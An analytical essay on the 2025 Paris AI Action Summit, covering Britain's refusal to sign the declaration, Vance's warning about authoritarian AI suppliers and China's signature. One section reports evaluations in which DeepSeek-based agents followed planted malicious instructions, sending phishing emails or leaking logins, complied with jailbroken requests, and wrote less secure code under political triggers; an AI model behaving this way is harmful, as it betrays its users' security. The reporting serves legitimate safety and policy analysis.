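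Later that afternoon the British government settled on its reason, which LBC reported in full. It felt that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge that AI poses to it. A spokesman added that the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

Ministers then kept to this wording. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer in the House of Lords on 26 February, Vallance (2025) gave the lack of practical clarity as the reason for not signing, and said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French and agreed with much of the declaration. In July Lord Effingham asked about the subject in the Lords, and Twycross (2025) replied to him by letter, repeating both points almost word for word. Baroness Twycross was the minister for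 gambling and heritage, so her letter is better evidence that the government had an agreed line than that it had thought again about Paris.

The line described the statement accurately, since the text gives the two UN bodies no tasks or powers and leaves out the security dangers discussed at Bletchley.

It is harder to see why this was a reason to refuse. Governments often sign thin texts, and this one would not have stopped Britain from pursuing security elsewhere. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what exactly the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In Computer Weekly, Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, questioned whether Britain objected to any particular part of the text or simply wanted to please Trump and investors.

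### "Too restrictive"

The British government complained in public that the statement did too little. One person close to the government gave the Financial Times the opposite reason for not signing, suggesting that the wording was "too restrictive".

Both could be true, since a text can be vague about what a UN panel is for and still contain a phrase that some department refuses to accept. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, gave this some support on the evening of 11 February when she said that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", as Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex. She was objecting to something in the text, whereas Downing Street had objected to things missing from it. A British government source in the Reuters story that PYMNTS summarised also spoke of specific language that Britain had been unable to amend.

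In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer of 7 March, Clark (2025) said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security. So British officials negotiated and did not get what they wanted, but nobody has said which words they tried to change. If they had asked for a paragraph on security and the French had refused, saying so would have been easy and would have made the official explanation much more convincing.

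The environmental language was probably not the obstacle, since Britain was willing to sign another text in Paris with "sustainable" in its title. The British government told the BBC that it had signed other agreements there, including on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Twycross mentioned the same two subjects in her letter. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* identifies these two agreements as the Coalition for Sustainable AI and a statement on cybersecurity. But the newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that neither Britain nor the United States signed the separate declaration on military AI.

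### Whether Britain followed Washington

A Downing Street spokesman immediately denied that the United States was the reason Britain did not sign, saying, "This isn't about the US." The next morning, when Sky News asked the communities minister, Alex Norris, whether Britain had sided with the new US administration, he said that this was not how the government made decisions (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’*, 2025).

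One of the denials was too sweeping to be believable. According to City AM, the prime minister's spokesperson told journalists on Tuesday that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". By then the press had been reporting the American objections for a day, and Kyle had called the United States an "unignorable force" when speaking to Politico. Perhaps the spokesperson meant only that the US had not formally told the UK its reasons.

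The evidence connecting the two refusals is circumstantial, and nobody has shown that the Americans asked Britain to stay out. The Times wrote that Downing Street appeared to have sided with Washington. Heise cited reports that the British government thought a joint declaration made sense only if the United States, as the leading AI nation, supported it too. If so, Britain was judging the value of the text as well as trying to avoid annoying an ally. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

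Britain also had a practical reason to be careful. Trump was imposing tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, which would affect British producers. The BBC understood that London would not immediately retaliate while it tried to stay on good terms with both Washington and the EU. Signing a French text that the Americans disliked would have gained Britain very little that week.

The most likely explanation is that British officials really thought the statement was weak, and that the American refusal made it easy to act on that opinion. It is hard to imagine Britain alone refusing to sign a non-binding text that it "agreed with much of", at a summit in a series it had founded.

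On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference and renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government also announced a new team to study the criminal misuse of AI and an agreement with Anthropic. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

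The renaming supports the official reason for the refusal to some extent, because it shows that security was a real priority for the government. It also suited Washington, where "safety" had gone out of favour. CSIS reported rumours at the summit that the American institute would soon drop the word too. The renaming therefore does not settle whether London was following its own policy, adjusting to Trump's, or both.

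### The argument from growth policy

In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke of the University of Manchester reject the idea that American pressure explains the UK's decision not to sign. They look for its causes in British economic policy, and describe governments since 2017 as swinging between an emphasis on growth and one on risk. Theresa May treated AI as part of an industrial strategy, Rishi Sunak put more weight on its dangers, and Keir Starmer moved back towards growth before Trump returned to office.

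Critch and Luke's main evidence is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. The plan treats light regulation as a strength and advises Britain to keep its advantage over "more regulated jurisdictions". They add that ministers had told regulators to do more for growth, forced out the chair of the competition authority and delayed a planned AI bill. The government knew that AI companies would be less likely to invest if it regulated their models more strictly. On this view, the refusal was consistent with Labour's other policies.

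This account helps explain the "too restrictive" remark and why Britain had become less interested in AI rules, but it is a weaker explanation of why Britain did not sign the statement. Critch and Luke write that the statement called for regulation, but it did not do so directly. France, which had written it, was seeking investment just as eagerly. The growth policy was already in place on 10 February, when Kyle was still negotiating, so it alone cannot have decided the matter. Ministers also continued to promise a law, and Twycross wrote in her July letter that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

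Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, told the BBC that his organisation "cautiously" welcomed the UK's refusal to sign. He questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy, and he liked the chance to keep working closely with "our US partners". His comments suggest that he saw both growth and the American alliance as reasons for the refusal.

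Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that by refusing to sign, the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and ethical AI. Members of Parliament raised the same concern. Clark gave the standard explanation in March when asked how the refusal had affected Britain's international reputation.

### How far the two objections agreed

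Taken at their word, the two governments wanted opposite changes. The United States reportedly objected that the statement gave too much room to international governance, while Britain officially objected that it was not clear enough about how such governance would work. If France had added a detailed plan for the UN panel to address Britain's objection, the text would have been harder for Washington to accept.

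The two countries also differed in how they declined to sign. British ministers said repeatedly that they agreed with much of the declaration, signed other texts in Paris and promised to keep working with the French, while Vance used the summit to attack European law. Kyle also still held the concerns raised at Bletchley. RUSI quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic".

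A text focused on security might have won over both countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in his RUSI commentary that the United States would accept cooperation more easily if it were limited to the security of the most advanced models, since that would not need broad rules for the whole economy. He advised against combining extreme risk, inclusion and faster adoption in one document at the next summit, because the result would be confused and weak. His proposal was close to what Britain said was missing in Paris, and it left out most of the language the Americans had reportedly objected to.

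## Vance's warning against authoritarian AI suppliers

In Paris, Vance discussed security mostly as a danger from foreign governments and said little about the technology itself. In a passage of less than two minutes towards the end of his speech, he told other countries that buying AI from "authoritarian regimes" would leave them at those regimes' mercy. He almost certainly meant China, though he didn't say so. His warning is fairly convincing for an AI service that runs on Chinese servers, but much less so for a Chinese model that people download and run themselves. DeepSeek, the startup whose R1 model had alarmed investors two weeks earlier, offered both.

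### The speech

New York Times journalist Sanger (2025) reported in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* that Vance took the stage at 10:50, after a short talk by Macron and a longer one by Modi. He spoke for fifteen and a half minutes. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then made four points: American AI would stay the "gold standard" worldwide, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to remain free of ideological bias, and the administration's policy would favour workers.

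Vance said that the United States had every part of the "AI stack", from semiconductor design to frontier algorithms and applications. He did not list chip manufacturing. Factories in Taiwan made most of the advanced chips that American companies designed, so his promise that the most powerful AI systems would run on chips designed and made in America was an ambition. He also wanted the United States to be the "partner of choice" for countries expanding their use of AI.

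Vance's criticism of regulation was mostly about Europe. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection law, the GDPR, which he said was so costly for small firms that some blocked European users. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He was also suspicious of large companies that asked for safety rules, because such rules might protect them from smaller competitors. In his view, the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

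However, Vance did say that "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, though he did not say what these would contain. He was less opposed to international rules than the American refusal to sign the Paris statement might suggest.

Vance cited an American image generator that had shown George Washington as black as an example of ideological bias. Google made the generator, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in the audience, according to the Times article in Storyfa. Vance predicted that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. He promised American workers a "seat at the table" in major policy decisions.

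The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told The Times that Vance's speech was the most forceful she had heard from a leader about the opportunities in AI. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, praised Vance for breaking with the gloom of the earlier summits. Sanger noted that Vance had spent no time on "guardrails" against abuse of the technology. That is true of rules for developers, but the passage on authoritarian regimes was about abuse.

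### What he said about "authoritarian regimes"

Vance's warning came under his third point, on bias, straight after his complaint about George Washington. In the text in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, it begins with the accusation that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. Vance said some authoritarian regimes had also "stolen and used" AI to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence services and surveillance, to capture foreign data, and to spread propaganda. He gave no example of a theft, so it is unclear whether he meant chip designs, model weights or something else.

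In response, he said, the United States would protect its AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, work with allies to extend those protections, and "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities" that threatened Americans and their allies. This part of the speech was closer to Biden administration policy than the rest, since that administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China from 2022.

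Vance then told the other governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes never pays off in the long term. He cited earlier technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", that these regimes had heavily subsidised and sold cheaply abroad. Some of those present had learned from experience, he said, that such a partnership meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wanted to infiltrate and seize the nation's information infrastructure. He told them to remember the Silicon Valley saying "If you aren’t paying for the product, you are the product" if a deal seemed too good to be true.

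Vance asked other countries to help keep American technology away from China and to reject Chinese technology themselves. The first request depends on the few allies that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them. The second depends on every possible customer, including developing countries that had come to Paris to ask for affordable access to AI. Vance told these countries that cheap technology had hidden drawbacks. He offered them partnership in general terms, but no financing or lower prices.

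Vance names neither China nor any Chinese company in the passage, but reporters had no doubt that he meant China. Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025), an AFP report, described the cameras and 5G equipment as products that China sells widely abroad. Worldcrunch saw the warning as a response to Macron, who had said the day before that he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including China.

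Taken literally, "authoritarian regimes" covers many more countries, including the United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy that was providing the largest share of Macron's new investment. In May 2025 Trump went to Abu Dhabi to announce a huge AI data-centre project there. American companies were mainly the suppliers in that deal, so it does not directly contradict Vance's warning about buying from such governments. But it suggests that the administration cared more about rivalry with China than about a country's political system.

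Vance also used the word "authoritarian" when he announced his third point, promising that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". A few minutes later he attacked European law for policing opinions. A European minister in the audience could reasonably have felt accused of a milder form of the same offence, which was a poor way to begin an alliance against Chinese suppliers. The R Street Institute saw no tension between warning about those suppliers and criticizing Europe, arguing that heavy European rules weaken Western technology companies and leave room for autocratic governments to take their place. This is probably the best argument for combining the two subjects in one speech, though it assumes that the rules seriously damage those companies.

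### The comparison with cameras and 5G

5G equipment is a worry because the supplier stays involved after the sale. A mobile network needs software updates and maintenance for many years, and a manufacturer that provides them could copy data or disrupt the network, particularly if its government orders it to. Removing the equipment is also slow and expensive. In 2020 Britain gave its mobile operators until the end of 2027 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks.

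An AI service that runs on Chinese servers is similar, and in one way worse, because everything users type or upload has to reach the supplier for the service to work. According to DeepSeek's privacy policy in early 2025, the company stored the data it collected in China, where the law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. The supplier can also change the model overnight or cut off a customer. By the time Vance spoke, a growing number of countries had taken steps to block DeepSeek's app on government devices, Free Malaysia Today reported. None of this proves that Chinese officials had read anyone's conversations, but a ministry would be careless to wait for proof before restricting the app.

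A downloaded open-weight model cannot send data anywhere by itself, and a hospital or ministry can run it on computers with no internet connection. DeepSeek then receives no data from it and cannot alter or withdraw the copy.

| | 5G equipment | Service on Chinese servers | Open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that reaches the supplier | Possibly some, through maintenance and updates | Everything the user enters | None, unless other software sends it |
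| Changes the supplier can make later | Software updates | Any change, at any time | None to a copy already downloaded |
| Supplier's power to cut off the user | Can stop updates and spare parts | Can end access at once | Can only stop releasing new versions |
| Cost of leaving | Replacing hardware across a network | Moving data and software to another service | Installing and testing another model |

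Vance's Silicon Valley saying applies quite well to DeepSeek's free app but hardly at all to the downloaded model, because a company cannot collect data from a model it does not operate. People also usually use the saying to complain about advertising, the business of several large American companies. The charge of subsidy is hard to apply to DeepSeek too, because a Chinese hedge fund had financed the company and DeepSeek attributed R1's low price to a small development budget. The state may also have supported DeepSeek, but Vance offered no evidence that it had.

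Running a model locally still leaves some risks. The first is censorship trained into the model by its developer. Chinese rules require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to comply keeps that training after someone downloads it. Users can partly undo this. Within about a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But a small company or a school is unlikely to do that work, or even to notice every subject on which the answers are slanted.

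Hidden flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code. A model could behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a particular word or situation comes up, either by accident or because somebody intended it. A model that only answers questions can do limited harm this way, but one that writes software or acts as an agent with access to email and files can do much more.

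A country that builds its public services around a Chinese family of models will also want later versions, and the developer might stop publishing weights or change the licence. This dependence is real, but much weaker than Vance's phrase "an authoritarian master" suggests, because the old version keeps working and switching to another model is much easier than replacing thousands of radio masts.

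On this measure, a closed American service can create more dependence than an open Chinese model. A foreign government that uses the American service sends its data to an American company and can lose access if the company or the US government cuts it off. Many governments trust the United States with that power more than they trust China, perhaps with good reason, but Vance's argument then depends on who the supplier is. He had just told the same governments which laws about American companies the US government would not accept.

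### What two evaluations found

Tests published later in 2025 give some idea of how large the remaining risks are. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June, released an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI compared them with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so the results apply to the downloadable weights and not the app.

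In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, an updated R1, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away login details. In another test, CAISI used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

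Only the last result is close to what Vance warned about. An easily hijacked agent is dangerous to its user, but the hijacker could be a criminal anywhere, and nothing in the test suggests that DeepSeek created the weakness for Beijing. The 94% figure is about people misusing a model, an important safety problem that has little to do with dependence on China. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. That is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but it probably affected which ones the department emphasised.

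In research published in November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike looked for hidden flaws more directly. It asked the original R1 to write code, then repeated the requests with political details irrelevant to the task. Without those details, 19% of R1's code had serious vulnerabilities. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike again used the downloadable model, so the refusals came from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

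CrowdStrike's finding is better evidence for Vance's concern than anything in his speech, because an organisation could run R1 on its own machines and still get worse code because of political triggers it would never think to test for. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have had side effects on its other work. The effect was fairly small for most practical purposes, since R1 wrote insecure code in nearly a fifth of cases with no political trigger, and users had to check its code anyway.

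Governments could therefore reasonably keep Chinese-hosted services off official devices but still allow downloaded models for some work, provided they test them and take particular care with agents and software for critical systems. Vance did not distinguish between hosted services and downloaded models in this part of his speech, and he did not mention R1 or open-weight models.

### Beijing's reply

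China responded on 12 February, when an AFP reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Vance's remarks and the American refusal to sign. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo replied briefly that China took AI safety and security seriously, supported innovation by Chinese companies, and had helped developing countries with capacity-building. He said China wanted AI technologies to be open-source and AI services to be easier to get. It opposed dividing countries by ideology, stretching the idea of national security too far, and turning trade and technology into political disputes.

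Guo's reply was mild by the standards of that press conference and did not mention Vance or the United States. A few minutes later, when a reporter asked about tariffs, he said that American actions "severely" violated World Trade Organization rules. He also called the Philippines' position on an American missile system "ridiculous". China had just signed the Paris statement and the United States had not, so he may have seen little to gain from a quarrel about AI.

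The objection about national security has some force, because an app sending data to China does not justify banning a model that runs locally. Guo's point about ideology also fairly described the speech, since Vance had divided suppliers by their political systems. But Guo did not respond to the accusations of surveillance, censorship and theft, and China draws ideological lines of its own when it tells AI services which values to uphold.

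His mention of open source was potentially his best answer, because a country that holds a model's weights depends much less on the supplier, but he didn't make that argument. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, noted that China says open-source AI will benefit everyone, while critics see it as a way to spread Beijing's influence. Both could be right, because a model can be free, useful and safe to run on one's own computer and still spread the Communist Party's view of Taiwan to millions of people.

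### Macron and von der Leyen

European leaders responded to Vance on regulation but said almost nothing about his warning on suppliers. Macron, who spoke after Vance, called global rules "the foundation, alongside innovation and acceleration" of AI's lasting success, which Free Malaysia Today took as a rebuff. Storyfa reported him as saying that without regulation, people would not trust AI and would end up rejecting it.

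Other remarks by Macron that day are harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025) quotes him as rejecting "any subjugation" and asking for a framework to prevent the use of AI for "mass control or destruction". The first phrase could apply to dependence on either power, and the second would fit Vance's complaint about surveillance states. But Macron also spoke briefly before Vance did, and the report does not make clear whether these remarks came before or after Vance's speech. Sources also disagree about who said that AI needs rules to move forward, one of the best-known lines of the day. The BBC attributed it to Macron, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*, while Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* attributes it to Modi.

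The Los Angeles Times reported that Macron presented Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling it and without relying too heavily on the United States or China. He thus agreed with Vance that technological dependence was a danger, but he did not see American technology as the solution.

Von der Leyen (2025) argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that Europe needed its "own, distinctive approach" to AI. She denied that the United States and China had already won the race, and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, of which investors and companies had pledged €150 billion. She defended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones. Like Macron, she promised to cut red tape. She also praised open source as a European strength, because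 it can spread quickly. Her text reads like a speech prepared in advance, so it is better evidence of European policy than of her reaction to Vance.

She met Vance that afternoon at the American ambassador's residence. Sanger, who was in the room at the start, found her restrained, even though she had issued a "blistering" statement on steel tariffs a few hours earlier. She praised what Vance had said about optimism and did not mention their differences over strategy. Vance then asked the reporters to leave so that the "real conversation" could begin. Chinese suppliers may have come up then, or over Vance's lunch with Macron. The White House's summary of the lunch, *Vice President JD Vance Meets with President Macron of France* (2025), mentions trade, Ukraine and French-American collaboration on AI models, but not China.

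European leaders had good reasons to avoid the subject in public. China's vice premier was their guest, his government was about to sign the summit's statement, and Vance had just combined his warning about China with an attack on European laws.

### The dinner at the Élysée Palace

Accounts agree that on the evening before his speech, Vance left Macron's dinner for the visiting leaders at about the time Zhang Guoqing spoke. They differ on whether he heard any of Zhang's remarks. If he left before Zhang began, he could not have been protesting against what Zhang said.

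Worldcrunch reported that Vance left the dinner just before Zhang spoke. According to Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, a Turkish report based on a Telegraph article, he left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". The Times was the most definite about his motive, reporting that he had walked out in protest at China's comments.

Only The Telegraph named a witness, Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner. Worldcrunch and The Times did not say how they knew what happened. The Telegraph's account is therefore the best of the three for the timing. Seux said Vance had clearly taken Zhang's speech as "pure anti-Trumpism", but Seux was guessing at what Vance thought.

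Vance may have left the dinner early in protest, given what he said about authoritarian regimes the next morning. But he also left early on Tuesday and skipped the leaders' group photograph, according to The Times. He was polite about the dinner in public, opening his speech by thanking Macron for a "lovely" evening and joking that he had gone for the company and the free wine. On Tuesday afternoon, when Modi called the dinner a good get-together, Vance agreed that it had been "very nice", according to pool reports by Cat Zakrzewski of The Washington Post.

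## Why China signed, and what its government delegation said

China probably signed the Paris statement because most of it repeated what Chinese diplomats had been requesting since 2023 and nothing in it conflicted with Chinese policy. The American refusal, which became clear only during the summit, probably mattered less, though Chinese state media made good use of it afterwards. These reasons are inferences. The government's own explanation was a few sentences from a Foreign Ministry spokesman the next day, and one of his claims about the statement is hard to find in its text.

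### Zhang's speech

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing addressed the summit on 10 February, the day before Vance. *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), the official English account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarises his speech. Zhang called AI an important driving force of a new technological and industrial revolution, and said China had always taken part in global cooperation on AI "with a highly responsible attitude". He credited President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023, with contributing "China's wisdom".

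He then asked other countries to promote the principle of AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits of AI more widely, and improve global governance. His one concrete proposal was an invitation to software developers to attend a conference in Shanghai later that month.

In Xinhua's account, Zhang mentioned "challenges" and offered to work with other countries to "safeguard security", but said nothing about severe risks such as catastrophic harm, loss of control or the misuse of powerful models, or about how to test such models. He may have said more in the hall. The Foreign Ministry repeated the same four requests two days later, again without mentioning risk, so the Chinese government evidently didn't think risk was the part of the speech to publicise.

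Two of Zhang's phrases mean slightly more in Chinese. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so "safeguard security" can include preventing accidents as well as protecting the state. "AI for good" is the usual translation of *zhineng xiangshan*, a slogan that also appears in the Chinese text of Xi's initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*). There it opens a paragraph on preventing terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and on caution in military uses. A Chinese official could therefore hear a faint reference to risk that most of Zhang's audience would have missed.

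Beijing did have a policy on the subject, although Zhang said nothing about it. The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns of "unpredictable risks", proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by risk level, and asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi repeated the demand for human control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and made awareness of risk the second of his four points, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping présente quatre observations sur le développement et la gouvernance* (2026). In Paris, on the same day as Zhang's speech, the former diplomat Fu Ying spoke about governing AI safety at a side event, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from CISS at Tsinghua University.

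The simplest explanation is that Zhang talked about access, investment and cooperation because his hosts wanted to discuss them.

### What China had already asked for

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He did so at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The initiative was therefore aimed at developing countries and the UN from the beginning.

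In the initiative, China argued that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". It called for AI technology on open-source terms, more say for developing countries, and UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese term for sanctions and export controls. The day before Xi's speech, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

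The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English one. In Chinese, the government objects to countries using an "advantage" in AI technology to manipulate public opinion, and to blocs that "maliciously" hold others back, but the English translation omits both quoted words. The government also asks suppliers to accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they sell to, but the English version has only "strictly abide by their laws", which is still more than Vance was willing to concede to the Europeans.

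China next took a resolution to the UN, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 sponsors. The United States had led a more general resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. Fortune (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role.

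The Chinese-led resolution is mostly about helping poorer countries with money, training and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also includes a request for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite against American export controls, though the wording is mild enough that the United States could accept it. The resolution is more cautious about open-source AI than the initiative is, and mentions potential risks as well as benefits.

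| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | UN capacity-building resolution, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN | Discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework | An "important role" in capacity-building | Start a Global Dialogue and a scientific panel |
| Open models | Share AI technology on open-source terms | Consider benefits and risks | Focus on open models, within each country's rules |
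| Developing countries | Equal rights, more representation, assistance | Finance, training, technology transfer | Urgent help with capacity-building |
| Human rights | "Rights and interests of humanity" | "Full respect, promotion and protection" | AI should be "human rights based" |
| Human control of AI | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exclusive blocs and coercive measures | Opposed | Not mentioned by name | Not mentioned |
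| Military AI | Countries should be prudent | Excluded | Excluded |

The Paris statement contained three of China's main demands, which is enough to explain why China found it easy to accept. European and Asian allies of the United States were also signing it. The statement left out China's complaint about blocs and export controls, which France had little reason to include while it still hoped the United States would sign.

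The Paris statement is also weaker on the control of AI than China's own initiative, which Xi personally launched. Chinese negotiators could have proposed a sentence about human control from that initiative, but nobody has reported that they tried to add one.

### The Foreign Ministry's account of the signature

On 12 February, in answer to a question from the state broadcaster CCTV, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that signing the statement showed China's "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI", according to the ministry. He said that participants had praised China's progress in AI and its principles for governing it. He added that the summit "spoke highly" of China's effort to get the capacity-building resolution through the General Assembly, and that the statement named the 2025 World AI Conference as a milestone.

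The part about the conference is accurate. The mention had some value for Beijing because it listed a Chinese conference alongside meetings run by the UN and UNESCO. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at that conference in July 2025.

The summit statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, contains no praise for the Chinese-led resolution. The signatories merely acknowledge "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions", at the head of their list of existing work on AI. They don't name the Chinese-led resolution or single out any country's work, and the plural covers the American-led resolution as well. Guo's sentence is loose enough that he may have meant praise from people at the summit, but most listeners would have understood him to mean the statement.

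Guo could have made a better claim by citing the statement's second paragraph, in which the signatories stress the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" and to assist developing countries in AI capacity-building. The Chinese-led General Assembly resolution had used the same words seven months earlier, with "disparities" instead of "inequalities". This shared wording is more substantial evidence of the resolution's influence than the statement's polite reference to UN resolutions.

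Chinese negotiators did not necessarily add the phrase. Drafters often copy UN language because governments have already agreed to it, and a French or Indian official could have done so without prompting from Beijing.

### "Human rights based"

The most awkward words for China, in the same paragraph, were "human rights based". By signing, it endorsed that approach to AI, although Western governments have for years accused it of using facial recognition and predictive policing software against Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

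The wording went further than Xi's initiative, in which China promised to respect the "rights and interests of humanity" (*renlei quanyi*) and avoided *renquan*, the ordinary word for human rights. But China had accepted the ordinary term elsewhere. In the Bletchley Declaration, it agreed that the protection of human rights needed to be addressed. The UN resolution that China led recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and repeatedly calls for the "full respect, promotion and protection" of those rights. It also mentions gender equality and linguistic diversity, so it already contained some of the vocabulary that reportedly bothered Washington in Paris.

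Beijing was also open about the phrase "human rights-based". Xinhua's English report on the signing, *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), listed it first among the qualities the signatories wanted AI to have.

China could comfortably accept the phrase because it has its own official understanding of human rights. Its government ranks the rights to subsistence and development first, which allows it to present low-cost AI for poorer countries as a contribution to human rights. The Paris statement doesn't define its adjectives or assign anyone to check compliance with them. China's acceptance of the phrase is therefore evidence of diplomatic flexibility, but hardly any evidence of how Chinese police will use AI.

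### How little a signature cost

The statement was non-binding, and nothing in it, including the passage on open models, required China to change its censorship rules. China could also accept the promise to address risks to "information integrity". In its Global AI Governance Initiative, it had already opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation, and its censors can describe much of their work as preventing these things.

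But the Paris statement's being non-binding can't fully explain why China signed it, because China has stayed out of other non-binding texts, including the Ministerial Statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In September 2024, at a separate meeting in Seoul on military AI, officials adopted a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. Two months later Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China probably didn't object to that principle. It may have objected to another passage or to the forum.

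The choice of forum may also have influenced China's decisions at the AI summits. China had accepted strong language on catastrophic risk at Bletchley, so the subject alone probably did not deter it from signing in Seoul six months later. The Seoul ministers planned more detailed work on dangerous capabilities while the United States and its partners were building a network of AI safety institutes without China. According to Geopolitechs, whose writer attended several side events in Paris, the Chinese delegation saw that network as a way to set AI testing standards within the West and exclude China. The Paris organisers asked governments to support UN bodies, where China has a seat by right. This difference would explain why China signed in Paris and not in Seoul, but Beijing has not given a reason for either decision.

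### The weapons declaration

France also published a declaration in Paris on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons (the weapons declaration). According to *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, a paper the French government wrote for a UN report on military AI, the declaration's backers committed not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

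The United States and the United Kingdom stayed out, as they did with the Paris statement. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reported 26 backers and named six of them: Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal. France's later paper gives 28, which suggests two more countries joined after the summit.

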